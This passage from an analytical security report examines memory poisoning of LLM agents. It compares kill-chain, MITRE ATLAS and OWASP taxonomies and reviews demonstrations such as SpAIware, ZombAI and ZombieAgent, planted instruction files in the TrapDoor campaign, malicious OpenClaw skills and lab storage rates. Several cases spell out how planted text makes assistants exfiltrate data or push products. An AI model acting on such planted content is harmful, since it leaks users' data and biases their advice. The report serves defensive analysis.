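The paper's own count of 36 attacks contradicts the strict form of the first premise, because no attack passed through all seven stages. Half skipped persistence, 25 skipped lateral movement, and 34 had no command and control through prompts. The count supports only the weaker premise that attacks pass through some of the stages.

The Brand X example shows how the chain applies to a delayed attack. For comparison, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) divides attacks on memory into writing, storing, retrieving and executing.

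| Event | Promptware stage | Phase in the memory survey |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday the assistant reads the article and saves a false preference | Initial access, then persistence | Write |
| On Wednesday the user asks about tax, and the entry has no effect | None | Store |
| Two weeks later the user asks about party drinks, and the entry comes back | None | Retrieve |
| The assistant recommends Brand X | Actions on objective | Execute |

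Only three of the seven promptware stages apply to this attack. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because the assistant has nothing to refuse. The attacker also has no use for a list of tools, new instructions or a second victim. The chain has no stage for the two-week wait or the request that ends it. Command and control and lateral movement are the only stages between persistence and the final action, and neither occurs here.

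Other work from 2026 treats this gap as the defining feature of the attack. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* divides an attack into a planting stage at interaction t and a trigger stage at interaction t + k. The promptware chain has no equivalent of k, which measures the dormancy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes memory poisoning as an attack that separates compromise from execution and keeps the dormant state in memory instead of in the model's parameters.

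Because of this omission, someone working from the promptware list could easily miss two points. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* calls retrieval the chokepoint that connects an old write to present behaviour, and notes that a detector examining one turn of conversation can't observe both the planting and the later action. Schneier and colleagues do cover filters that screen retrieved content, but they group them under persistence with defences that act when the content first enters memory, although these are separate opportunities to stop an attack and may be weeks apart.

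The order of the stages is also doubtful for retrieval-dependent persistence. An email is already in the mailbox before any model reads it, so in a sense persistence comes before initial access. In the January paper's account of a poisoned support ticket, the text sits in the ticket system, enters the context when a developer asks for a summary, and only then gets past the model's safety training. Six of the seven stage names are also names of ATT&CK tactics, which MITRE deliberately leaves unordered, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the stages don't follow a strict order.

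Stages can also merge. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to shared memory stores and synchronised profiles as ways for an attack to reach many agents, whereas a private memory would limit it to one. When several agents share a store, a single planted entry can achieve persistence and lateral movement at once, leaving a defender no chance to stop the attack between the two stages.

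### Other ways to divide up the same attacks

McHugh maps the chain onto seven components of a prompt injection, such as the carrier, the payload (the instruction that states the attacker's aim) and the return channel that carries results to the attacker. The mapping is many-to-many, so command and control, for example, corresponds partly to the return channel and partly to a payload that fetches further instructions. McHugh treats the stages as optional, with no fixed order, and prefers the mapping to a sequential diagram.

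Some of McHugh's labels differ from the promptware ones. The calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate smart-home devices, which Schneier and colleagues counted as lateral movement. McHugh classes the same attack as capability abuse, under privilege escalation, because the assistant already had permission to operate the devices. Both descriptions are reasonable, but lateral movement suggests isolating applications from each other as a defence, whereas capability abuse suggests giving the assistant fewer permissions.

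McHugh also records persistence in a separate field from how the text arrived. A poisoned configuration file, for example, takes effect when the agent reads it, some time after it arrives. A separate field fits delayed attacks better than a single stage does, but it records only where the content is stored, such as memory or a document collection, and not how long it stays inactive or what activates it.

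Damianakis and Psounis go further and exclude reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement from their scheme, grouping them under "lifecycle". They classify only how an attacker constructs the text, and regard memory poisoning as a new channel for familiar constructions. If they are right, planted text need not look different from text meant to work immediately. A filter might recognise it as an injection but could not tell from the wording that it would take effect later, unless the attacker had written a condition into it. The delay comes from where the system stores the text and when it loads it again.

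### The authors' reply

Schneier and colleagues anticipated much of this. In the January version, they wrote that attackers may skip or combine stages, or carry them out at the same time. They offered the framework as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

This is a fair answer to the complaint that the list is incomplete, but it weakens the argument for breaking one stage. That argument requires that the attack needs the stage, and a thinking aid can't show that it does. A delayed attack needs storage, retrieval and action by definition, whether or not the promptware chain has names for them.

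As a thinking aid, the chain is most useful for comparing products. Schneier and colleagues suggest assessing an application by how many stages it makes possible, so that one with no memory, few connections and no powerful tools counts as lower risk. This is sensible for data theft and worms, but it could mislead for planted preferences. A shopping assistant that has a memory but can't send email, run code or contact other agents would look fairly safe, even though it has everything the Brand X attack needs.

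## How MITRE and OWASP classify planted memory

In the promptware chain, planted memory is one form of the persistence stage. MITRE gives it a separate entry in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, also gives it a separate entry, in a list of ten risks for AI agents. SpAIware, the 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT's memory, is a good case for comparing the three schemes.

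### The ATLAS entries

ATLAS contains tactics, techniques, mitigations (MITRE's term for countermeasures) and case studies. Each case study is either an "incident" or an "exercise", and MITRE breaks it into steps. For each step, MITRE gives the technique, the goal it served and the step that followed, so case studies are ordered, unlike the tactics.

MITRE added the first entries written for agents in September 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025). Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques from its work with MITRE. That work drew on Zenity's open-source list of attacks. MITRE's announcement lists the same 14 plus a "triggered" form of prompt injection. MITRE also began to rate the evidence for each technique as "feasible" if it worked in research, "demonstrated" if it worked in an exercise on a realistic system, or "realized" if an attacker used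 it in a real incident.

The entry for planted memory is AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080). In the July 2026 release of the ATLAS data, MITRE (2026) defines it as manipulating the context of an agent's model, which lets an attacker change the agent's behaviour persistently. It has two sub-techniques:

- Memory (AML.T0080.000): the attacker gets instructions or false preferences into the feature that carries information from one chat to later ones.
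- Thread (AML.T0080.001): the attacker's instructions stay in a single conversation and affect the rest of it.

Only Memory is clearly a delayed attack in the sense used here. A poisoned thread can affect an agent's responses for a long time, and MITRE points out that in a shared Slack channel, one person's message can change how the agent later responds to everyone else. But the text is still in the conversation, so the attack doesn't need a separate storage or retrieval step that a defender could block. An incident report that cites only AML.T0080 doesn't specify whether the attacker poisoned the agent's memory or a thread.

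Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) covers changes to an agent's configuration files, such as changes to its standing instructions or to the setting that makes it ask a person before acting. These changes affect every agent that shares the file. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) covers getting data out through a tool, for example by having the agent send an email. MITRE rates AML.T0086 "realized" and both AML.T0080 and AML.T0081 "demonstrated".

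The distinction between memory and configuration can be small. In Claude Code, a line planted in the user's rules would count as a configuration change, and the same line in the agent's own notes would count as memory poisoning, although both files reach the model in the same way.

### What MITRE has changed since

MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). The number of mitigations rose from 26 in September 2025 to 37 in July 2026. MITRE added the first six mitigations written specifically for agents in October 2025, a month after the techniques.

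Two techniques from the same autumn involve a delay. Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) covers text that an attacker sends through a channel such as email or a support desk for an AI system to read later. Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094) covers instructions that take effect only after a future event, such as a keyword or the user's next message.

In January 2026 MITRE added the technique AI Agent (AML.T0108), in which an attacker uses the victim's own agent for command and control. The entry lists planted memory as one way to keep that control. In March MITRE added AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), which covers tampering with a tool.

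In July MITRE rewrote a neighbouring entry, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), to make the boundaries clearer. A false document in a company wiki now belongs under AML.T0099, a page on the attacker's own website may count as Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078), and a tool built to return malicious text counts as AML.T0110. These boundaries depend mostly on who controls the place where the text is stored, whereas Schneier and colleagues divide persistence by how the text gets from that place to the model.

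MITRE still rated the Memory sub-technique (AML.T0080.000) "demonstrated" in July 2026, five months after Microsoft reported prompts from 31 companies aimed at assistants' memories. Automation Switch, a website that summarised Microsoft's report, lists the sub-technique as a match. Perhaps MITRE doesn't regard marketing as the work of a threat actor, or wants evidence that an attempt succeeded. A "demonstrated" rating doesn't mean that nobody has tried the technique outside a research exercise.

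MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes new AI-focused techniques for business networks in ATT&CK version 20, released in October. The ATLAS data from July gives equivalent ATT&CK numbers for some techniques but not for AML.T0080.

### OWASP's risk list

The sixth risk in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06). In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry describes the core issue as an agent carrying untrusted input forward instead of just processing it. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the entry covers attackers who poison document stores, memory or context windows. They may aim to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's reasoning or set off hidden behaviour across sessions or agents.

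ASI06 is therefore broader than AML.T0080. It includes poisoned document stores, which MITRE can classify under AML.T0099, and gradual harm. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives the example of repeated small changes that shift an agent's stored knowledge over time.

This breadth suits a risk list, which helps people who build agents plan for different kinds of failure. A technique catalogue records what attackers do, in enough detail for an analyst to compare two incidents or look for gaps in a team's defences. If an agent stores web pages and support tickets unchecked, its builder may not care much which of them a false entry came through, but an analyst needs to know, and the label "ASI06" alone doesn't specify it.

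A risk entry can also cover the whole life of a stored item. The defences in PointGuard's summary include checking content when the agent writes it, letting unverified items decay, and having a person review high-risk recalls. Decay acts while an item is dormant, a period for which the promptware chain has no stage. The summary proposes these defences but does not test how well they work, and PointGuard sells products for some of this work.

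### SpAIware and the September 2024 fix

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, and describes it in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. When the user asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website or document, text there makes ChatGPT save a memory. That memory becomes part of every new conversation even if no search retrieves it (retrieval-independent persistence), and it makes ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server.

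The attack sent data out through a weakness in how ChatGPT displayed images, which Rehberger had reported in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory feature. In December 2023 OpenAI added a safety check on links, but only in the web version. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that outside content could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He submitted the combined attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

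OpenAI's fix closed the route by which the data left, but did not change how memories were stored or retrieved. Embrace The Red states that a website could still plant memories, and advises users to review what ChatGPT has stored about them. The fix would not have stopped a planted preference for Brand X, because that attack doesn't send any data out.

### ZombAI, a few weeks later

Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes Rehberger's next demonstration, ZombAI. ChatGPT again saved a planted memory after reading a web page, but this memory made it return to pages where the attacker could leave new instructions. The attacker could then change the plan without tricking the user again. Rehberger used this to alter other stored memories and make ChatGPT generate an image. He also extracted data again, through a site that OpenAI's link check allowed.

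He disclosed this to OpenAI in early October 2024. He recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before storing a memory, that OpenAI revisit the link check, and that ChatGPT stop using tools automatically once the conversation contains untrusted content. He doesn't mention a fix in his account.

The two demonstrations are a small test of the premise that blocking a stage ends an attack or makes it hard to resume. The September fix stopped SpAIware in its original form, but planting still worked, so Rehberger had to replace only the last step and did so within about a month. He had been studying this product's weaknesses for more than a year, so an ordinary attacker might have needed longer.

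### One case under three schemes

The labels below come from matching each event to the published definitions and aren't official classifications. MITRE does have a case study of an earlier Rehberger demonstration, which it classes as an exercise. In that demonstration, a shared Google document planted false facts in ChatGPT's memory.

| Event | Promptware chain | ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
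| ChatGPT reads a hostile web page | Initial access | Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078), LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| ChatGPT saves the attacker's memory | Persistence; also privilege escalation in the January version | Memory (AML.T0080.000), AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | ASI06 |
| The memory waits for the next conversation | None | None | ASI06 |
| A new conversation brings the memory into use | None | None for SpAIware; Delay Execution (AML.T0094) for ZombAI | ASI06 |
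| SpAIware: ChatGPT sends the conversation to the attacker | Actions on objective | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | ASI01 |
| ZombAI: ChatGPT fetches new instructions | Command and control | AI Agent (AML.T0108) | ASI01 |
| ZombAI: a new instruction alters stored memories | Persistence | Memory (AML.T0080.000) | ASI06 |

All three schemes have a label for planting memory. The promptware chain and ATLAS also separate ZombAI's remote control from the planted memory that makes it possible. MITRE's AI Agent entry describes ZombAI almost exactly, but MITRE created the entry more than a year after Rehberger's disclosure. The Memory sub-technique came a year after SpAIware. Some lag is natural because the catalogue relies on published cases, so defenders can't take a missing entry as a sign of safety.

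Saving the memory gets more labels than any other step, since ATLAS treats it as a result of prompt injection, a use of a tool and a case of memory poisoning. The goal of the tool use is also open to interpretation. MITRE classified tool use as privilege escalation in a case involving the coding tool Cursor, but as execution in one involving Claude's computer-use agent. It classified the jailbreak in the Claude case as defense evasion, whereas Schneier and colleagues classify jailbreaking as privilege escalation. Two analysts could therefore both report privilege escalation in the same attack but be referring to different events.

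MITRE covers the last step of SpAIware under AML.T0077, because the attack relied on the app displaying an image. The step is easy to mislabel as AML.T0086 because data leaves through an agent, but that technique requires a tool.

### Delay, trigger and origin

AML.T0094 is the ATLAS technique that comes closest to recording a delay. It covers delays like the one in a related case study, where Rehberger postponed an action to the next turn because Google had stopped its Gemini assistant from using sensitive tools in the same turn as untrusted text. That delay is much shorter than the two weeks in the Brand X example. The technique also requires an instruction tied to a future event, as in ZombAI. The Brand X entry had no such condition, and it went unused only because the user had no reason to ask about drinks.

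None of the three schemes has a place to record how long a planted entry stays dormant. MITRE gives each case study a single date and links its steps in order, but it has no field for the time between steps. Defenders therefore could not learn the typical delay from even a complete set of case studies.

The trigger has a label only when the attacker specifies it. ATLAS has a sub-technique called Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002), but it covers an attacker finding out which events start an agent. A user's request for party drinks has no label. This makes sense for a catalogue of attackers' behaviour, since the user has done nothing wrong, but the request is also a defender's last chance to check the entry before it affects an answer.

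The schemes don't record the origin of an individual entry either. An analyst must already know that an attacker planted a false preference to label it AML.T0080.000.

### What a defender gets from the label

A shared label lets defenders combine evidence from different attacks. For example, MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped the attacks to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. If planted memory is one of them, a single defence against it could counter several attacks.

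The AML.T0080.000 label indicates little about an attack's severity. It covers both SpAIware, which copies every conversation, and the Brand X preference, which only promotes a soft drink. The label also doesn't include a success rate.

MITRE's catalogues differ in whether they link the label to a countermeasure. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through "artifacts", the things an attack touches, such as files or network traffic. The D3FEND entry for AML.T0080, MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (2025), lists no artifacts, so it isn't linked to any defence. Two related entries, MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* and MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, also list none. The most likely explanation is that MITRE hasn't yet filled in the entries for its newer agent techniques, and the gap is not evidence that memory is impossible to defend.

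ATLAS does link a countermeasure. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, counts one mitigation for AML.T0080, and its entry for the Memory sub-technique points to Memory Hardening (AML.M0031). As revised in July 2026, this mitigation asks operators to:

- control who and what can change an agent's memory;
- limit the size of the memory and how often it changes;
- record the source of every update and keep earlier versions, so that they can undo a bad one;
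- monitor reads and writes for unusual patterns.

The third item is provenance, and it would supply the origin that the label lacks.

Another ATLAS mitigation, AML.M0030, recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data enters the context, much as Rehberger advised OpenAI. Applied to the tool that writes memories, it should have stopped SpAIware at the planting step. It is less useful in later sessions because the system has to know that the data is untrusted, and by then the planted text looks like one of the agent's own notes. To keep the restriction in force, the system would have to store each memory's source and check it whenever the memory is loaded.

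## Demonstrations and real-world cases

SpAIware and ZombAI are good evidence that attackers could have planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory in 2024. They are not evidence that anyone did this to a real victim. News reports and incident databases often lose the distinction, so it helps to sort the public record into three grades of evidence:

- Demonstration: researchers get a real product to take in attacker-chosen content and act on it later, using accounts or systems they control.
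- Attempt in the wild: someone outside a research project puts such content where other people's agents will load it. The attempt may fail.
- Confirmed harm: investigators show that a particular person or organisation lost something because an agent acted on planted content.

A case counts as confirmed harm only if there is evidence that the agent stored the attacker's content, retrieved it and acted on it, and that someone suffered a loss. If an attacker changes a stranger's saved memories but nobody can show a loss, the case counts as an attempt.

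### Four demonstrations on commercial systems

Johann Rehberger, who built SpAIware and ZombAI, also planted false facts in the memory of Google's Gemini assistant (*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Embrace The Red). *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes a calendar-invitation attack on three Gemini-powered assistants, which Schneier and colleagues use as a main example of their kill chain. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, about a chatbot running on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI agents. In January 2026, the security company Radware described another attack on ChatGPT in *ZombieAgent*.

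| Target | Where the text waited | What set it off | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Embrace The Red) | Gemini's saved information about the user | A short reply such as "yes" caused the save, and a question about the user brought the entry back | Gemini stored false personal facts, including the user's age | Google rated both likelihood and impact as low |
| Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant (Nassi and colleagues) | Calendar invitations, emails and shared documents | A question about upcoming events, often followed by a "thanks" | Gemini deleted events, opened windows and started a video call | Google added user confirmations, link checks and injection detectors |
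| Test chatbot on Amazon Bedrock (Unit 42) | A summary of the earlier session | Any later conversation | The chatbot sent the user's conversation history to an outside server | Amazon said an existing safety feature, which the test left off, prevents this |
| ChatGPT (Radware) | Saved memory, together with an email in the user's inbox | Every later message | ChatGPT leaked data before each reply | OpenAI fixed the flaw after 81 days |

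Rehberger's attack on Gemini involved two delays. The first arose because Google blocked Gemini from using sensitive tools, including its memory tool, in the same turn as untrusted text. Gemini therefore saved nothing when it read the hostile document, but saved the memory one turn later, when the user replied. The second delay was the period the memory lay dormant, which ended when Rehberger himself asked Gemini his age.

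Gemini also displayed a notice when it saved the entry, with a link to the full list of memories, so an attentive user could have caught the attack. This partly supports Google's low rating. Rehberger objects that the effect on an individual user could still be significant. The two views are compatible, since an attack that is rare across all users can still be serious for one of them.

The calendar attack relied on retrieval-dependent persistence, so the attacker had no guarantee that the text would ever take effect, as Schneier and colleagues note. The invitation also has to reach the calendar, and some users' settings block invitations from strangers. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting, but they don't measure this.

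Nassi and colleagues do not demonstrate a new attack on saved memory. Their abstract lists "permanent memory poisoning" as one of five threat classes, but for that class they cite an earlier blog post about Gemini. The paper and the blog post should therefore probably be counted as one finding.

Nassi and colleagues also rate 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They work out likelihood from six factors, such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker would need. This measures how easy an attack would be for someone who wanted to try it, not how many people do. Google's statement, by contrast, understates the evidence by calling the techniques "theoretical", since the researchers had filmed the attacks.

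Unit 42's demonstration is the weakest of the four as evidence about a real product. The researchers built the travel chatbot themselves, using Amazon's default settings for writing summaries. They didn't turn on Bedrock Guardrails, which Amazon says provides effective protection, so the test can't show whether it does. They agree with Amazon that the attack doesn't reveal a flaw in Bedrock itself.

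The test shows how planting can escape notice. The chatbot answered the user's question normally, and the hidden text in the hostile web page affected only the summary that the system wrote when the session ended, after the last message the user saw. A developer can set Bedrock to keep such summaries for up to 365 days.

ZombieAgent best fits the definition of a delayed attack because it planted an entry in ChatGPT's saved memory that took effect in new chats. OpenAI had already tried to prevent this kind of attack by blocking ChatGPT from using its memory after it had opened a connected service, such as Gmail, in the same chat. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then open the mailbox. Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days of the first report, but the fix took until 16 December 2025. Radware reports a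 "100% success rate" for one version of the attack but doesn't give the number of trials.

In a demonstration, Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

ZombieAgent and the Bedrock attack are better evidence of persistence than of long dormancy. In both, the planted text was designed to take effect at the first opportunity and remain active. A memory entry that stays inactive for weeks, like the Brand X preference, may be harder to notice, but it makes a less impressive demonstration.

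*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four ways within about ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

### Companies that asked to be remembered

The clearest public evidence of real-world attempts comes from Microsoft, which in February 2026 reported the promotional prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 prompts from 31 companies in fields such as health, finance, legal services and recipes. One company sold security products. All were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. It traced the trend to free tools for adding such buttons to websites, whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

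The 50 are distinct prompts, not victims, and one prompt might have reached a single reader or a million. Microsoft describes the prompts as attempts and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred in later tests. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked a button, how many assistants saved anything, or how many later answers changed. It gives customers a way to search for users who clicked, but a click shows only that the assistant received the text.

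Parts of Microsoft's report can make the attacks look more successful than its evidence shows. Near the top, a finance chief clicks one of these buttons and weeks later commits millions to a cloud provider on the assistant's advice. Microsoft labels the story hypothetical and the provider fictitious, but then adds, "This isn't a thought experiment." Real attempts were made, but the financial loss is part of the hypothetical story. The report also includes a picture of an assistant that had saved a website as a trusted source. Microsoft invented the website to illustrate the method, so this part is a demonstration.

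The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entries contain AI-generated summaries and carry a warning that they don't represent the OECD's official views. One entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), reports "over 50 companies" instead of 31. It classifies the case as an incident instead of a hazard because harm "is realized as Microsoft has tracked actual attempts". But attempts can fail, so tracking them doesn't show that harm occurred.

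The monitor makes a similar mistake about Radware's research. According to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix, but Radware describes only its own tests and mentions no victims. A count of harm cases based on this database would therefore include a laboratory demonstration and a set of marketing prompts whose effects are unknown.

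### Instruction files in the TrapDoor campaign

The security company Socket identified more than 34 malicious software packages, in over 384 versions, in the TrapDoor campaign of May 2026. The packages were on three public sites where programmers get reusable code. According to The Hacker News (2026), they posed as tools for cryptocurrency and AI developers and stole passwords, access keys and digital wallets.

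Several packages also targeted the victim's coding assistant by changing the files that hold its standing instructions, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. Hidden text in these files told the assistant to run a supposed security scan, which would find secrets and send them to the attackers. The attackers also proposed adding such files to well-known open-source AI projects, including LangChain.

This is planted content even under a narrow definition, and in MITRE's terms it is a change to an agent's configuration. The published evidence is only of an attempt. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether such files could get into projects through ordinary contributions. The Hacker News doesn't report that any project accepted one or that any assistant ran the scan.

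Even a confirmed theft would be hard to attribute to the agent. TrapDoor's packages also ran ordinary malware that could steal the same secrets directly and used scheduled jobs and other conventional methods to stay on the computer. A developer whose access key was stolen would need the assistant's logs to find out whether the planted instructions contributed.

### OpenClaw skills

Users of the AI agent OpenClaw can add skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub, where several security companies found hundreds of malicious skills in early 2026. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, attributed 314 of them to one publisher. These skills told users to download and run an outside program during set-up. In the example VirusTotal traced on a Mac, that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* also describes a campaign that tricked users into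 downloading malware. The marketplace gave attackers a new way to deliver familiar malware, and they didn't need the agent to remember anything.

Two skills left instructions for later sessions. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes one, devinism, whose installer adds "reminders" to two files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs. The reminders may remain after a user deletes the skill. The other, wake-up, has the agent process a file every four hours and contact a server for new instructions.

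Neither skill was clearly criminal. Devinism's creator presents it as an AI religion and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread, and VirusTotal says wake-up looks like an art project or a social experiment. Both were publicly available, so they are closer to real-world attempts than to laboratory tests. VirusTotal warns that someone could use the same methods to permanently weaken an agent's safety rules, but doesn't report that anyone has. It also doesn't say how many users either skill affected.

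ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal screen the skills it published. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening hadn't blocked. One of them, money-radar, closely resembles the Brand X example. It offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, however, it made the agent fetch a list of products from the publisher's website and recommend them through referral-tracking links. The publisher could change the list after the skill was installed, so a user who installed it in March and asked about brokers in May would have received the recommendations the publisher wanted to make in May.

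The money-radar skill seems to qualify as planted content under the broad definition, because a skill is a form of procedural memory and the user presumably didn't know about the publisher's interest in the answers. Unlike a planted memory, though, the skill was something the user chose to install.

If installed skills do count, letssendit, another of the five, comes closest to confirmed harm. It directed many users' agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's digital wallet before the launch of a new token, so that the operator could buy it cheaply and sell to outsiders at a higher price. Unit 42 refers to several confirmed launches, so people may well have lost money, but it gives no figure for losses and identifies no victims. OpenClaw has since deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

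### Missing counts, delays and losses

None of these investigations documents a person or organisation that lost money or data because an agent acted on a planted memory. Nassi and colleagues list the small number of real-world attacks among the reasons the industry sees the risk as low. Later coverage also tends to present the problem as a future one. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an analysis for the security company Forcepoint, calls memory poisoning "an emerging attack class". O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) introduced it as a technique that researchers were now warning about.

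The published numbers can't be combined into an incident count because they measure different things. Microsoft counted prompts, Socket counted packages, and VirusTotal and Unit 42 counted skills. Nobody can count incidents or work out an end-to-end rate for attacks in the wild without knowing how many agents stored the content and how many later acted on it.

These sources also don't report how long planted content stayed dormant in any real case. A threat analyst interviewed by O'Flaherty says an assistant may act on a false entry "weeks later", and the finance chief in Microsoft's example also waits weeks, but both are illustrations. The demonstrations don't show how long real attacks stay dormant either, because the researchers decided when to ask the next question. Bedrock's 365-day limit is only the longest the service will keep a summary. These sources therefore provide no field data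 to support the kill-chain premise about time to respond in the case of planted memory.

### Why harm could go unreported

The evidence needed to confirm harm is usually split between several parties. An email provider may see the link that carries a prompt, the assistant's vendor holds the saved memory and the later answer, and only the user knows what they bought. Microsoft reviewed email links that led to several companies' assistants but could not see what most of those assistants stored. Users also have trouble noticing the harm, because a biased recommendation looks like ordinary advice. Microsoft adds that users who become suspicious may not know how to check.

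Automatic scanning misses some cases too. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports the project's warning that a skill which uses natural language to direct an agent to do harm "won't trigger a virus signature". Counts based on signatures, which are known patterns that scanners look for in files, will therefore understate the share of harmful skills that use planted instructions rather than conventional malware. VirusTotal now also uses a language model to analyse what a skill tells the agent to do, which should help, although Unit 42 still found harmful skills that had passed the screening.

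Vendors' reporting systems mostly collect reports of flaws rather than of harm to users. Under a bug bounty, a company pays researchers who show that its product has a weakness, which produces a steady supply of demonstrations. Someone who finds a strange entry in their assistant's memory has no exploit to submit. Even professionals can have trouble with these systems. In December 2024, the security company Tenable tried to report a way of injecting memories into ChatGPT. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records that OpenAI repeatedly directed the company to a bug bounty site it could not use. An OpenAI employee then confirmed that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable delivered its report the same day. OpenClaw's reporting process was at an earlier stage in February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the project had let signed-in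 users flag suspicious skills and planned to publish a formal process for security reports. A flag identifies a skill but doesn't record what happened to the people who installed it.

The way vendors classify reports can also hide cases. Google treated Rehberger's Gemini finding as an abuse issue, and OpenAI had closed his first report about false memories as a model safety issue. If vendors sort customers' complaints the same way, some real attacks may never reach the records that security analysts consult. After fixing a flaw, vendors also rarely have to say whether they looked for earlier misuse. Radware's timeline for ZombieAgent ends with OpenAI's fix and doesn't mention any search for victims during the 81 days before it.

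It is also possible that little harm has occurred. The criminals behind TrapDoor and the ClawHub malware could persuade people to run programs, which can steal passwords immediately. An attacker with that option has little reason to plant a memory and wait for the right question. Planted memory makes more sense for an attacker who wants to influence advice over a long period, which may be why the companies in Microsoft's report were marketers. Such an attack would cause many slightly worse purchases, which few people would report.

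Assistant vendors can best tell whether harm is rare or only unreported. Microsoft published phrases common to these prompts, such as "trusted source" and "in future conversations". Subject to privacy rules, a vendor could search its users' saved memories for similar wording and count how many matching entries had later affected an answer. Microsoft sells an assistant with saved memories, but its report doesn't include such a count.

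## How often planted content is stored, and what prevents it

Vendors haven't published counts of planted memories, so estimates of how often planting works come from laboratory tests. The fullest test is *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka et al., May 2026), which reports in its abstract that GPT-5.5 stored the attacker's false memory in up to 99.8% of tests.

This rate measures only storage, not retrieval or action. When the researchers followed planted memories through all three steps, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 3.0% to 66.0% of attempts, depending on the model. Those figures apply only if the user later asks for something related.

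### Six models and two memory designs

The researchers took 700 documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, patents and code, and paired each with an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs the goal was to change how the assistant talks to the user, for example by planting a false brand preference, political belief or health condition. In the other 200 the goal was an action, such as leaking data or sabotaging a routine task. In each test, a user asked an ordinary question about a document that contained the attacker's text. A second language model then judged whether anything the assistant saved had the meaning the attacker intended.

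The tests covered two memory designs: the assistant saves memories with a tool, or a separate memory manager saves them afterwards. The manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false memory could reach it only through the reply.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs: assistant saves | Preferences and beliefs: manager saves | Actions: assistant saves | Actions: manager saves |
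|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The headline figure is the highest of these 24 storage rates, and it also depends on the attack. When the researchers used an attack from earlier work against GPT-5.5 in the same setting, the model stored the false memory in only 4.2% of tests.

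The storage rate also depends on the manager. When the researchers replayed the same conversations through five inexpensive managers, the rate across all six assistants ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the rates in the manager columns are probably near the high end for this design.

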